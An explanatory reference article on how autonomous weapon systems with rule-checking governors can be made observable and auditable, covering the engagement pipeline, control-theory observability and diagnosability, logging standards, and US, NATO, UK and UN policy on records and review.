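# Transparency, observability and auditing in governed autonomous weapon systems

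## What is a governed autonomous weapon system, and what would a reviewer want to know?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A governed system also contains a governor, a component that checks each proposed use of force against encoded rules and permits or blocks it. The rules come from the law of armed conflict, the limits of the mission, and the rules of engagement, which are a military's own orders on when its forces may use force. An engagement is one use of force against one target, from first detection to the weapon's effect. Afterward, commanders, investigators and lawyers may need to establish what happened and why. Because no operator chose the target, much of their evidence has to come from data the system exposed or stored.

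Weapons of this kind predate current AI by decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for shooting down missiles and aircraft, entered service in 1980, and more than twenty other states later adopted it. According to *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the Phalanx searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages threats, then assesses the result, all without operator input. Militaries have mostly used such weapons against missiles and military aircraft in places with few civilians. Sari, an international lawyer at the University of Exeter, expects machine learning to extend their use to more kinds of targets and places.

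*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, set out an early design for a governor in 2009. When asked whether the Pentagon would adopt it, Ronald Arkin told the technology writer Paul Hyman, "You have to ask them."

### The definition and its edges

The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, covers any weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets "without further intervention by an operator". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out that this definition depends on what a person still has to do, not on how sophisticated the technology is. The category includes operator-supervised weapons, whose engagements a person can stop but need not approve. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets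 that an operator has selected.

The same weapon can be autonomous or semi-autonomous depending on how it is used. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone made by the US company Anduril. The drone can carry out the whole mission cycle by itself, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. Military policy and operating procedure therefore make a potentially autonomous weapon semi-autonomous. A reviewer needs to know more than the weapon's model to determine who or what selected the target.

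Definitions remain in dispute. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that the common definition is broad enough to include landmines, which the US directive expressly excludes. In 2017 the British defence ministry used a much narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The UN expert group on the subject, CCW GGE LAWS (2025), added "identify" to the usual two verbs, so its draft concerns systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the convention's member states met in November 2026 and agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".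 The American wording may also change, because the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year.

### One engagement, step by step

Operators might send an armed aircraft to search a bounded area for mobile rocket launchers. Before it takes off, people choose the category of target, build the profile that the software will match against, and set the level of confidence that a match must reach. For this reason, Sari argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that target selection is never fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous weapon.

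Over the search area, the cameras record light and heat as a stream of frames, each with a time and a position. Detection software marks the regions of each frame that probably contain an object. A classifier then compares each region with the categories it has learned and returns a label and a confidence score. The score must reach a set threshold before the system may act on the label. For example, if the output is "rocket launcher, 0.93" and the threshold is 0.90, the label meets this requirement.

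How far a commander can rely on a high confidence score depends on the conditions in which the software produced it. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a study of how commanders can give such weapons binding instructions in advance, gives the example of a ground vehicle whose software reports with 95% confidence that an enemy truck is ahead. In normal light, with the expected obstacles and a scene close to the training data, a commander could rely on that figure. In fog, or when the vehicle ahead is of a kind absent from the training data, the software might report the same 95% even though the figure is much less reliable.

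Next, the software tracks the object by linking detections from successive frames and treating them as one moving object. It outputs a track, which contains an identity number, a position, a speed and the label. The track has to last from the first detection to the strike. If two vehicles cross and the software attaches the track to the wrong one, that vehicle gets the other's label. The perception component does all of the sensing, detection, classification and tracking.

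The decision component takes the track and the mission instructions and sends the governor a proposed action, for instance to engage track 14 within the next forty seconds. In the imagined aircraft, the governor might check whether the position is inside the permitted area, whether the category is on the permitted list and whether a protected site is nearby. It then passes on a result for each rule and an overall verdict. When the governor described by Arkin and colleagues intervenes, it notifies the planning software, which can then look for another course of action, and tells the operator about the possible breach. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for writing legal rules as clauses that machines can check, puts some of the checks on board, so that the device blocks a forbidden manoeuvre even without a radio link and sends back the records of its verdicts once the link is restored.

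Human approval is optional at this point, since an autonomous weapon by definition does not need it, though an operator may be watching and able to stop the weapon. Under *Law at the Speed of AI*, commanders can designate classes of engagement that go ahead only if named officers also consent. When a person does approve, the step passes on an authorisation with their name and the time.

The last stage is the effect, when the weapon fires or releases and the system may collect further images to assess the result. The system's actions can differ from its plan, so *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026), a framework for civilian robots, includes a layer that compares intended with actual behaviour and flags any discrepancy.

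The frames, regions, labels, scores, tracks, proposals and rule results in this account are intermediate data, which one component passes to the next. Any system with separate components produces such data, but the data is soon lost unless someone designed the system to save it. An end-to-end model, a single learned model that maps sensor input to action, has no separately specified steps, so it does not produce the same intermediate data.

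### Weapons and software that recommends targets

Militaries also use decision-support software that performs only some of these steps. It may detect objects, rank them and recommend targets, but a person decides and a separate weapon applies the force. Sari distinguishes this software, which informs a human decision, from an autonomous weapon system, which engages targets directly and is therefore subject to the law on weapons. When decision-support software is used, an investigator can ask the decision-maker what the screen showed and why the recommendation seemed sound, but the people involved in using an autonomous weapon may never have seen the target.

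Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande dispute this boundary in *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. They argue that the decision to strike increasingly lies in the software that fuses sensor feeds, assigns targets and directs many drones at once. They would count that software as an autonomous weapon system in its own right if it can select and engage targets without an operator. Anyone who has to reconstruct a strike has reason to agree, because the drone's own record might show only that it carried out a command from elsewhere.

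### The law that applies to an attack

Three principles of the law of armed conflict govern each attack, whatever the weapon.

- Distinction requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attackers expect it to cause incidentally would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
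- Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, and to take feasible steps to avoid or reduce civilian harm.

Autonomy complicates the duty to verify targets. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information about the target, judging how reliable that information is, characterising the target in law, and confirming that the object under attack is the one characterised. Rocket launchers may well be military objectives as a category, but the object in front of the sensor could be, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van. An operator who picks a particular target can finish all four tasks before launch. The Israeli Harpy is launched without a particular target. It flies to an area, searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems and dives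 on a match. People decided beforehand that hostile radars are military objectives and built the library, but the weapon gathers the information, assesses the match and selects the emitter it attacks.

The International Committee of the Red Cross disagrees with Sari's conclusion that part of the duty stays open after activation and that a machine may carry it out. As Sari reports its position, people must make the legal judgments and must satisfy themselves at the moment of activation that every possible strike will be lawful. The disagreement affects who is responsible more than it affects what evidence is needed. On either view, an investigator who asks how a particular object became the target has to examine what the sensors and software did after launch.

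### Four kinds of review

Different people examine a weapon for different reasons, and evidence that satisfies one of them may be of little use to another.

Engineers looking for a technical fault ask which part of the system failed, and why. The Department of Defense's directive calls for technology that relevant personnel can audit, and it counts human error, malfunctions, lost communications, coding errors, cyber-attacks, jamming, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations as causes of failure. Several of these can look identical from outside. A good decoy and a badly trained classifier both lead the system to label the wrong object with high confidence, but they need different remedies.

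People who assess civilian harm try to determine who was killed or injured, what was destroyed, and whether the engagement was the cause. Their assessment does not depend on finding a fault or a crime, since a weapon can work as designed in a lawful attack and still kill civilians. The directive's term "unintended engagement" is narrower. It covers force against people or objects that commanders and operators did not intend to target, along with collateral damage beyond what the law, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Civilian harm within those limits is excluded, but assessors still have to count it.

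Command and criminal investigators need to establish whether a person broke an order, a rule of engagement or the law. Commanders can respond to the findings with discipline, new orders or retraining. A prosecutor has to prove an offence, and usually also what the accused knew or intended, so the information available to each person at the time matters as much as the truth about the target. The investigation may cover decisions made well before the engagement. *Meaningful human command* describes the Australian process, in which officials and commanders make separate decisions to deploy a weapon and to employ it. The decision to employ it covers targeting permissions, operating parameters and rules of engagement. Every stage can be evaluated afterwards, and the military must keep an auditable trail of its decisions. Arkin proposed a similar review for the governor, in which a message would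 go back to military lawyers after an action. Arkin hoped this would discourage soldiers from illegal engagements.

Before a weapon is used, lawyers conduct a weapons review to determine whether its use would breach international law in some or all circumstances. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of victims of war, requires this of the states bound by it when they study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon. The United States is not bound by the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. Software makes a review harder to finish, because an update can change the weapon after the lawyers have examined it. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes tying each review to a registered state of the model, so that investigators could check after an incident whether the version in use was the one that passed.

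### The six review questions

Most of what these reviewers need comes down to six questions about an engagement.

1. What did the sensors pick up? The answer lies in the images and signals themselves, with their times and positions, and in any gaps that smoke, jamming or a broken sensor left in them.
2. What did the software infer? This covers the detections, labels, confidence scores and tracks, including the labels that the classifier considered and ranked lower.
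3. Which rules and settings applied? Reviewers need the software version, the threshold, the permitted area and categories, the governor's rules, and whether the weapon was in a mode that required approval.
4. Who approved? Someone activated the weapon and someone set its limits, even if nobody approved the particular strike. What each of them could see at the time belongs to the answer.
5. What did the weapon do? The proposal, the governor's verdict, the command to fire and the point of impact are separate facts, and they may not agree.
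6. What was really there? The weapon's data may contain a rocket launcher at 0.93 where an ice-cream van stood. Reviewers have to test it against other evidence, such as wreckage, witnesses, hospital records or images from another source.

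## What counts as observability in a military autonomous system?

Engineers call a system observable when someone outside it can work out its internal state from its outputs. The idea comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes. Rudolf Kalman introduced it in 1960, in *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, to deal with quantities that a controller needs but that no instrument measures directly. Kalman used "state" to mean the smallest set of numbers an engineer must know at one moment to predict what the system will do next. The outputs are whatever instruments can measure, such as the speed of a car or the altitude of an aircraft.

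A reviewer of a weapon has much the same problem. The software's labels, scores and rule results are part of its state, but the reviewer has only what the system transmitted or stored.

### Kalman's test and a worked example

In the simplest case, a system moves in steps with no outside influence:

x(k+1) = A x(k)

y(k) = C x(k)

The state at step k is x(k), a list of n numbers, and the measurement is y(k). The matrix A, a square table of numbers, turns the state at one step into the state at the next. The matrix C picks out what the instrument measures. The successive readings are therefore C x(0), CA x(0), CA² x(0), and so on.

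To test for observability, an engineer stacks C, CA, ..., CA^(n-1) into one matrix and finds its rank, the number of rows left after discarding any that can be made by scaling and adding the others. If the rank is n, the readings determine x(0) and every later state. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2010) show that if the rank is lower, some non-zero state contributes nothing to any reading, so adding it to the true state leaves the record unchanged. Recording for longer does not help, because higher powers of A add no independent rows.

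A vehicle driving along a straight road at constant velocity has two state variables, position and velocity. If each step lasts one second, the new position is the old position plus the velocity, and the velocity stays the same, so the rows of A are (1, 1) and (0, 1).

If the instrument records position, C is (1, 0) and CA is (1, 1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2 and the vehicle is observable. Readings of 100 metres and, one second later, 112 metres give a velocity of 12 metres per second. One reading is not enough, since a vehicle at 100 metres could have any velocity.

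Now suppose the instrument records velocity instead. C is (0, 1), and CA is also (0, 1), so the rank is 1. The readings are 12, 12, 12 and so on, whether the vehicle started at 100 metres or at 5,000. An hour of these readings, 3,600 in all, cannot determine the position, whereas two position readings determine both position and velocity. The choice of variable therefore matters more than the number of readings. Gilbert (1963) made the general point that some behaviour of an unobservable system cannot be determined by measuring the available outputs.

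Instrument readings also contain errors. Stanford's *Observability and state estimation* (2009), another set of lecture notes, adds terms for sensor noise and outside disturbance. More readings help to average these out, but they cannot supply a missing row. The same notes assume that the engineer knows A and C. Without knowing A, the engineer could not infer the velocity from the two position readings of 100 and 112.

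### Why weapon software does not fit the linear case

The state of a governed weapon is a mixture of numbers, category labels, operating modes, rule results and approvals, and most of the steps between them are not multiplication by a fixed matrix. For example, if a confidence threshold is 0.90, scores of 0.91 and 0.99 both pass, and a log that contains only "passed" doesn't show which score occurred. A score of 0.899 fails, even though it is almost the same as a score that passes.

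Kalman wrote in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (1963) that "nothing is known about nonlinear problems in this context". Robert Hermann and Arthur Krener later extended observability to nonlinear systems, but their methods suit smooth equations better than software that switches between labels and modes.

Kalman showed in 1963 that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both completely observable and completely controllable (inputs can steer it to any state). Very different internal systems can therefore produce the same outputs from the same inputs. By analogy, a reviewer who has only a weapon's input images and the shots it fired may be unable to tell which of several possible mechanisms connected them.

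### Diagnosability

The theory of discrete-event systems is a closer fit for weapon software. It describes a machine as a sequence of events, such as "valve opens" or "pump stops", only some of which an outside observer can see. *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory of fault diagnosis to practical problems at two companies in the early 1990s. Ford wanted cars to detect faults in their own components while running. Johnson Controls wanted to find stuck valves and failed pumps in heating and ventilation systems, where there are few sensors and the faulty parts are hard to reach.

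Meera Sampath and colleagues published the standard definition of diagnosability in 1995. A fault is diagnosable if an observer can detect every occurrence of it with certainty within a bounded number of later events. More exactly, there must be a number n such that, whenever any run continues for at least n events after the fault, every possible run that would have looked the same to the observer also contains the fault.

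In the tracking error described earlier, two vehicles cross and the software attaches a track to the wrong one. Suppose the log contains only the track number and its position over time, and track 14 turns left after the crossing. Either the rocket launcher turned left, or the launcher went straight on and the software followed a van. Both runs produce the same log, so the error is not diagnosable, however long the log continues. If the software also stored the object's measured length in every frame, and the two vehicles differed in length, the log would show the change within a few frames.

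Lafortune and colleagues explain a standard way to check diagnosability, in which engineers run two copies of the model side by side and search for a pair of runs that look identical when only one contains the fault. The computing time grows only as a polynomial of the model's size, so the check is practical for fairly large models. However, it requires a model, and Sampath's team put a lot of work into describing how each component could fail. The search will miss any failure that engineers did not think to include.

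How long it takes to diagnose a fault also matters. *Runtime Verification* (2026), a set of lecture notes, distinguishes immediate, eventual and bounded diagnosis. In one of its examples, an error always shows up eventually, but the system can produce normal-looking output for any number of steps first, so diagnosis is guaranteed eventually but not by any fixed deadline. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) bases its deadline on the physical system. When a power supply fails and a battery takes over, the alarm has to come before the battery runs out.

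An observer may also be able to detect a fault without being able to identify it. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) calls a system isolatable if an observer can identify the type of fault within a bounded number of events. A record might prove that the weapon mislabeled an object without showing whether the cause was a decoy or a badly trained classifier. The paper assumes that each run contains at most one type of fault. An investigator of a real strike can't assume this, because jamming, a coding error and a human mistake could all contribute to the same engagement.

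Sensors can fail too. *A Uniform Framework for Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems with Unreliable Sensors* (2022) allows the same event to produce different readings at different times. A reviewer can then conclude that a fault occurred only if every possible run that fits the readings contains the fault, including runs in which a sensor misreported. In a weapon's data, a gap could mean that nothing was there or that a camera dropped out, and the record should show which.

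### What software engineers mean by the word

Software engineers use "observability" for both a practice and the data that supports it, usually logs, metrics and traces. A log entry records an event, for instance that the governor permitted a proposal at 14:02:07. A metric is a measurement over time, such as the number of camera frames lost each second. A trace follows one piece of work through every component, in this case from the frame to the label, the track, the proposal and the verdict.

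*Traccia* (2026), which presents a governance platform for AI systems, distinguishes observability from monitoring, which only establishes whether a system is working. It treats traces as central because an auditor cannot retrieve the reasoning behind an action without them. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026), a design for software that supervises AI agents, similarly notes that ordinary operating systems provide data on the resources a program used, but not on why it took an action or whether it had permission. A weapon's maintenance data could likewise include processor load and battery voltage for every second of the flight but contain nothing about the target.

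*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) proposes an "observability axiom" that requires an auditable record of every operation with a side effect, much as a database logs each change. This would capture a command to fire, but it might miss a classifier's decision to ignore a bus, which changes nothing outside the software and could be the most important event in the engagement. A rule for weapons would have to cover inferences and refusals as well as actions.

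The two traditions complement each other reasonably well. Control theory and diagnosability provide a question with a definite answer, which is whether the outputs determine a particular fact. Logs, metrics and traces provide the outputs. Collecting all three doesn't guarantee that they determine the fact, and *Traccia* goes too far when it describes protected records of this sort as "immutable ground truth". An unalterable entry reading "rocket launcher, 0.93" is good evidence of what the classifier produced, but much weaker evidence that there was a rocket launcher.

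### A working test for records

This reference proposes its own test for whether a record is sufficient to answer a review question. The record is sufficient if the answer is the same for any two runs that leave the same record. A run is one possible course of events in an engagement, both inside the weapon and around it. The record is whatever the reviewer can read.

R(r) is the record that run r leaves, and Q(r) is the answer to the question for that run. The test requires that Q(r1) = Q(r2) whenever R(r1) = R(r2). Kalman's rank condition is this test for a linear system when the question is "what was the starting state?" Diagnosability is the same test when the question is "did this fault occur?" and the observer may wait a limited time for the answer.

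A single pair of runs can prove that a record fails the test, but proving that a record passes is harder because the argument has to cover everything the weapon and its surroundings might have done. The test also requires certainty, whereas most investigators weigh probabilities, so researchers have developed probabilistic versions of diagnosability since the 2000s. A record that fails the test may still make one answer much more likely than another, but the reviewer will need other evidence to settle the question.

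A record that consists only of video from the aircraft's camera shows much of what the camera picked up and may help to establish what was really there, but it does not show what the software inferred. In one run, the classifier returned "rocket launcher, 0.93" against a threshold of 0.90. In another, it returned 0.62 after someone had lowered the threshold to 0.60. The vehicle, flight path and explosion are the same in both runs, so the video is the same too. A viewer also cannot tell whether the governor permitted the strike or was switched off, or whether an officer approved it.

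A raw sensor dump is a far larger record. Suppose it contains every frame, radar return and position fix from the flight, but not the software version. An investigator who ran the data back through the software might get "rocket launcher, 0.93" from version 4.1 and "lorry, 0.71" from version 4.2, and could not tell from the dump which version was used on the flight. This is the same problem as the unknown matrix A. A version number of a few characters would do more to solve it than another terabyte of images, though the investigator would also need the threshold, the governor's rules and the other settings.

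Even then, replay has limits. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* warns that exact replay of probabilistic reasoning may be impractical and recommends replaying mainly the part that enforces the rules. Replaying that part requires all the inputs that influenced the original decision, including classifier outputs and the policy version. Replay also cannot show who approved the strike, because approvals never passed through the sensors.

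Finally, whether a log passes the test depends on who can read it. Suppose the log contains every label, score, rule result, setting and approval, but only the manufacturer can read it. The manufacturer's engineers may be able to use it to answer every review question except what was really there. A military investigator who receives an encrypted file and a two-page summary can use only the summary, which many different runs could have produced. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that outside audits of AI systems typically have only limited visibility into internal processes and logs.

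### Observability and four related terms

Observability is the degree to which someone can determine a system's internal states from its outputs and records. Transparency is the availability of information about the system to a stated group of people. The manufacturer's log is an example of observability without transparency. A system can also be transparent without being observable. A defence ministry could publish the design documents, the test results and the rules that the governor enforces, but if the weapon stored nothing in flight, nobody would be able to reconstruct a strike.

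Explainability is the degree to which a person can get understandable and correct reasons for an output. An operator's screen might read, "Matched rocket launcher, inside permitted area, no protected site within 500 metres." This message is easy to understand, but it is not correct if the software matched the vehicle because of its shadow. Whether recorded data can expose such a mistake inside a neural network is a difficult question.

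Traceability links an outcome to the data, software version, settings and people that produced it. After a strike, an investigator could use these links to identify the software build, its training data and the officer who set the classifier's threshold to 0.90. The links might still not show why the classifier gave the vehicle a score of 0.93. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* proposes measuring traceability for each decision. A factor in a decision counts as traceable if a documented chain connects it to a specific sensor reading. A second measure captures how much of the chain exists when some of it is missing, which can help an investigator judge how useful an incomplete record is.

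Auditability is the extent to which an authorized person can examine the records against stated criteria. If a complete and readable log shows a threshold of 0.75, but the orders never specified what the threshold should be, an auditor can establish the value but cannot say whether it broke a rule. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) cites a definition in which traceability, accessibility, reproducibility, transparency and explainability all improve auditability, so a weakness in any of them can weaken an audit.

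Other authors draw these distinctions differently. In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) say that transparency requires observability throughout an agent's life, with activity logs and decision records as the minimum. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (2022) divides transparency into visibility of what happens inside the machine and visibility of the human decisions made around it. This division is useful for weapons because people choose the target categories and the threshold before launch. When a contract or policy calls for a "transparent" weapon, it is worth checking which of these meanings the drafters intended.

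### Transparent to whom?

IEEE, the international engineering association, has a transparency standard for autonomous systems in general, *IEEE 7001-2021*. Its principle is that people should always be able to find out what made a system act as it did (IEEE, 2021). The standard names five groups who need information: users, the wider public, people who certify systems, investigators, and expert advisers in legal or administrative proceedings. Each group has its own five-level scale, which matches the finding in *Think About the Stakeholders First!* (2022) that no single approach to transparency serves everyone.

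Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, members of the group that wrote the standard, describe the scales in its draft. In every case an assessor checks only whether the required property is present. For users of a robot, level 1 is a manual, while level 3 is a function that answers the question "why did you just do that?" For accident investigators the levels build on one another, and the draft's requirements for robots are roughly these:

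| Level | What investigators must have |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A device that records and plays back the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical actions |
| 3 | The same log in an existing open or industry format, with high-level decisions added |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions as well |
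| 5 | Tools from the designers that help investigators visualise the log |

The video-only record from the aircraft would reach about level 1. Early driverless cars had a similar weakness, according to the IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, because investigators could learn from their event recorders what went wrong but not why. Level 4 comes much closer to what a reviewer of a weapon needs. However, the requirements in this shortened form don't mention the software version or the settings, so a robot could apparently meet all of them and still leave a reviewer unable to tell which rules applied.

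The scales are independent, so a system can be at level 4 for investigators and level 0 for the public. It complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for only one group. Winfield and colleagues therefore call it misleading to say only that a system complies. They want designers to choose each level by assessing the ethical risks. In their example of a hospital cleaning robot, level 3 is enough for investigators because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. By the same reasoning, a weapon with a learned classifier and a licence to use force should reach at least level 4 for investigators.

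The five groups apply imperfectly to the military. Operators and commanders are the users, and the lawyers and engineers who approve a weapon resemble certifiers. Investigators and legal experts keep their roles. The public is the hardest group to fit because it includes civilians near a strike. Under the draft's lowest level for this group, a machine would identify itself as autonomous at the start of any interaction. Few armed forces would accept that for an aircraft searching for rocket launchers, but they could more easily inform the public afterward.

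### Live and retrospective observability

Operators and investigators also need information at different times. Winfield and colleagues treat transparency as both a real-time property and a way to trace past events. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* gives a real-time example, a robotic taxi that alerts a remote operator when it is about to leave the conditions it was designed for.

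Live observability has to meet a deadline. If the decision component proposes to engage track 14 within the next forty seconds, an operator who could stop the weapon must learn of a tracking error within that time. If the error shows up in the data only after a minute, an investigator can still diagnose it, but it is too late for the operator to act on it. The operator also has limited attention and perhaps a poor radio link, so a few well-chosen items, such as the image, label, score and a warning about fog, are likely to help more than the full log.

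Investigators have weeks rather than seconds, so they can work through far more data than an operator can, but only if the system saved it. A live display may have shown everything the operator needed without saving any of it. When a weapon destroys itself on impact, any data it stored on board but did not transmit may be lost. Investigators also need a record of what was on the operator's screen, because a log of the software's internal states doesn't establish what the operator could have known at the time.

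Opposing forces must have neither kind of access, a requirement that control theorists call opacity. Lafortune and colleagues call a system opaque if an outsider can never be certain that it is in one of its secret states. For every run that ends in a secret state, there must be another run that looks the same from outside and ends in an ordinary one. They compare this to plausible deniability. An armed aircraft would be opaque in this respect to someone watching from the ground if it circled in the same way whether it was searching, had found a match or was waiting for approval.

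Opacity is closely related to a lack of diagnosability, but a weapon can be diagnosable to its reviewers and opaque to enemy intelligence because the two observers see different things. Reviewers should be able to read the stored record, whereas the enemy should see only the weapon's outward behaviour. Opacity is harder to verify than diagnosability. Lafortune and colleagues report that no polynomial-time method can check its strong form, in which every secret run must look the same to the observer as some run that is not secret.

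The separation can also fail in use. An enemy might intercept the live feed or recover the stored log from a wreck. Encryption reduces both risks, but it brings back the problem of the manufacturer's log, since an investigator without the key cannot read the data either.

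## What do military policy and law require?

Since 2023, US policy has required the technology in autonomous weapons to be auditable. It does not specify what a weapon must record, how long the military must keep the record, or who outside the Pentagon may examine it. NATO and the United Kingdom use similarly general wording, and the UN talks have produced no rule on records. The stronger legal reasons to keep records come indirectly, from the duties to review a weapon before use and to investigate suspected violations afterward.

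### Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and 2023

The first version of Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense issued in November 2012, had no provision on audits. The closest was a rule that the operator's interface must "provide traceable feedback on system status". The directive did not define "traceable", and the rule was meant to help operators make good decisions about engaging targets. An interface could do that by showing, for example, that a target track came from the infrared camera, without saving any record for an investigator.

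The Department of Defense replaced this text in January 2023. The interface must now provide "transparent feedback", and a new clause on the weapon's hardware and software requires designers to choose appropriate technology and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". The clause also applies to semi-autonomous weapons.

| Subject | 2012 text | 2023 text |
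|---|---|---|
| Operator's interface | "traceable feedback on system status" | "transparent feedback on system status" |
| Audit | No provision | "auditable by" relevant personnel |
| Ethical principles for AI | None | Five, one of them headed "Traceable" |
| Collecting data once the weapon is in service | No provision | The Pentagon's director of operational testing sets standards |
| Legal review | Covers weapon systems | Expressly covers modifications as well |

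"Traceable" remains in the 2023 text as one of five principles the department adopted for all its AI in 2020. It requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedures and documentation". Most of this concerns the system's development. An investigator could learn from such documents which images were used to train the classifier, but not what the classifier returned for a particular vehicle.

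The provisions on data come closer to requiring a log. After a weapon's first operational tests, programs must collect system data as the director of operational testing instructs. The same paragraph requires further testing of any changes to the system, to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Engineers could check for such degradation with failure counts and average error rates from many flights, which would not let anyone reconstruct a single strike.

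### "Appropriate" and "relevant personnel"

The 2023 directive does not specify log content, a retention period or an outside auditor, so how much its auditing clause requires depends on the clause's qualifiers.

One requirement is that a weapon's design take into account the potential consequences of an unintended engagement or of outside interference. A weapon that could kill many people by mistake should therefore be easier to audit than one that only jams a radar.

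The word "appropriate" leaves more room for interpretation. The directive also uses it in its best-known rule, that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations described that standard in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level of judgment changes with the environment. A program office could use similar reasoning to defend a log that records little, perhaps by arguing that a small drone has no room for a recorder. Some flexibility is reasonable, since a gun that shoots down missiles and an aircraft that searches for launchers produce different data, but an auditor can't judge whether a log is adequate without some minimum standard.

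The directive does not define "relevant personnel" either. The phrase could include operators, commanders, military lawyers, investigators or the manufacturer's engineers. The technology has to be explainable *by* these people, which seems to mean that they must be able to explain it, not that the weapon must produce explanations itself. A program office might argue that it has complied if one engineer at the manufacturer can explain the classifier, even if the investigating officer cannot understand it.

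The approval process does little to fill these gaps. Before the military fields most new kinds of autonomous weapon, two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify seven points. These include transparent feedback to operators, a monitoring regime and consistency with the AI principles, but they do not repeat the requirement that relevant personnel be able to audit the weapon's technologies and data sources. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the approval requirements in cases of urgent military need, but this leaves the auditing requirement in force because it is in a different part of the directive.

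### The update ordered in June 2026

In NSPM-11, the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that deadline passed in September 2026. A search in early December found no published version newer than the 2023 one. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it, so it is unclear whether the auditing clause remains.

Under the memorandum, the update must be consistent with a general policy that military AI be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Auditability, explainability and traceability are not on that list. The closest term is controllability, which the memorandum defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes of a system" and to take corrective action. A live display might be enough for that, although monitoring outcomes over several months would require stored data.

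Two other provisions of the memorandum could help a reviewer. It bars companies from materially modifying an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, which should leave some trace of each change of version. It also orders a policy on AI in national security systems that includes reporting requirements. However, a classified annex will deal with sensitive issues, so there could be detailed rules on records that the public cannot see. A smaller difficulty is that the memorandum orders an annual review of the directive. The rules could therefore change every year, and an investigator would have to establish which edition applied when the military approved the weapon and which applied on the day of the strike.

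### NATO and the United Kingdom

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021. One of them, "Explainability and Traceability", is that AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". NATO, its member states or both may carry out the checks. Despite its heading, the principle does not require a reason for each output, or a link from an outcome to the software version, settings and people behind it. It is a political commitment, and member states have to turn it into rules for their own forces.

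The British defence ministry has gone further toward doing so with JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, an internal rulebook published in November 2024 that covers all military AI, including weapons. It puts into practice five ethical principles that the ministry announced in 2022. Under the principle of understanding, relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and designers must make the means of understanding them "an explicit part of system design".

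The British principle is better for a reviewer than the American principle of traceability in that "outputs" covers a particular label or score, whereas the American text refers to the technology and how people developed it. JSP 936 also requires defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, so a reviewer should have someone to ask. But the British principle has the same two qualifiers as the American clause. An operator who knows what a score of 0.93 usually means might appropriately understand it during the mission, so the principle could be met even if the software deletes the score a minute later.

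### The UN talks

In the UN talks on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), states have moved away from explicit wording on traceability. Under the expert group's working draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), states "must" have "effective internal mechanisms for the investigation, reporting and appropriate action" when an incident may involve a violation of the law of armed conflict. They "should" provide understandable interfaces, conduct legal reviews, and review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. The draft contains no rule on logs, and because the mechanisms are internal, the state that used the weapon would conduct the investigation.

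Ray Acheson reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (2026) that some participants at a January consultation objected that the draft lacked previously agreed wording on predictability, traceability and reliability. A few also wanted legal reviews, testing and training to be obligations. States bound by Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already have to conduct legal reviews, and the draft leaves existing legal obligations in place, so this complaint matters most for states outside the protocol.

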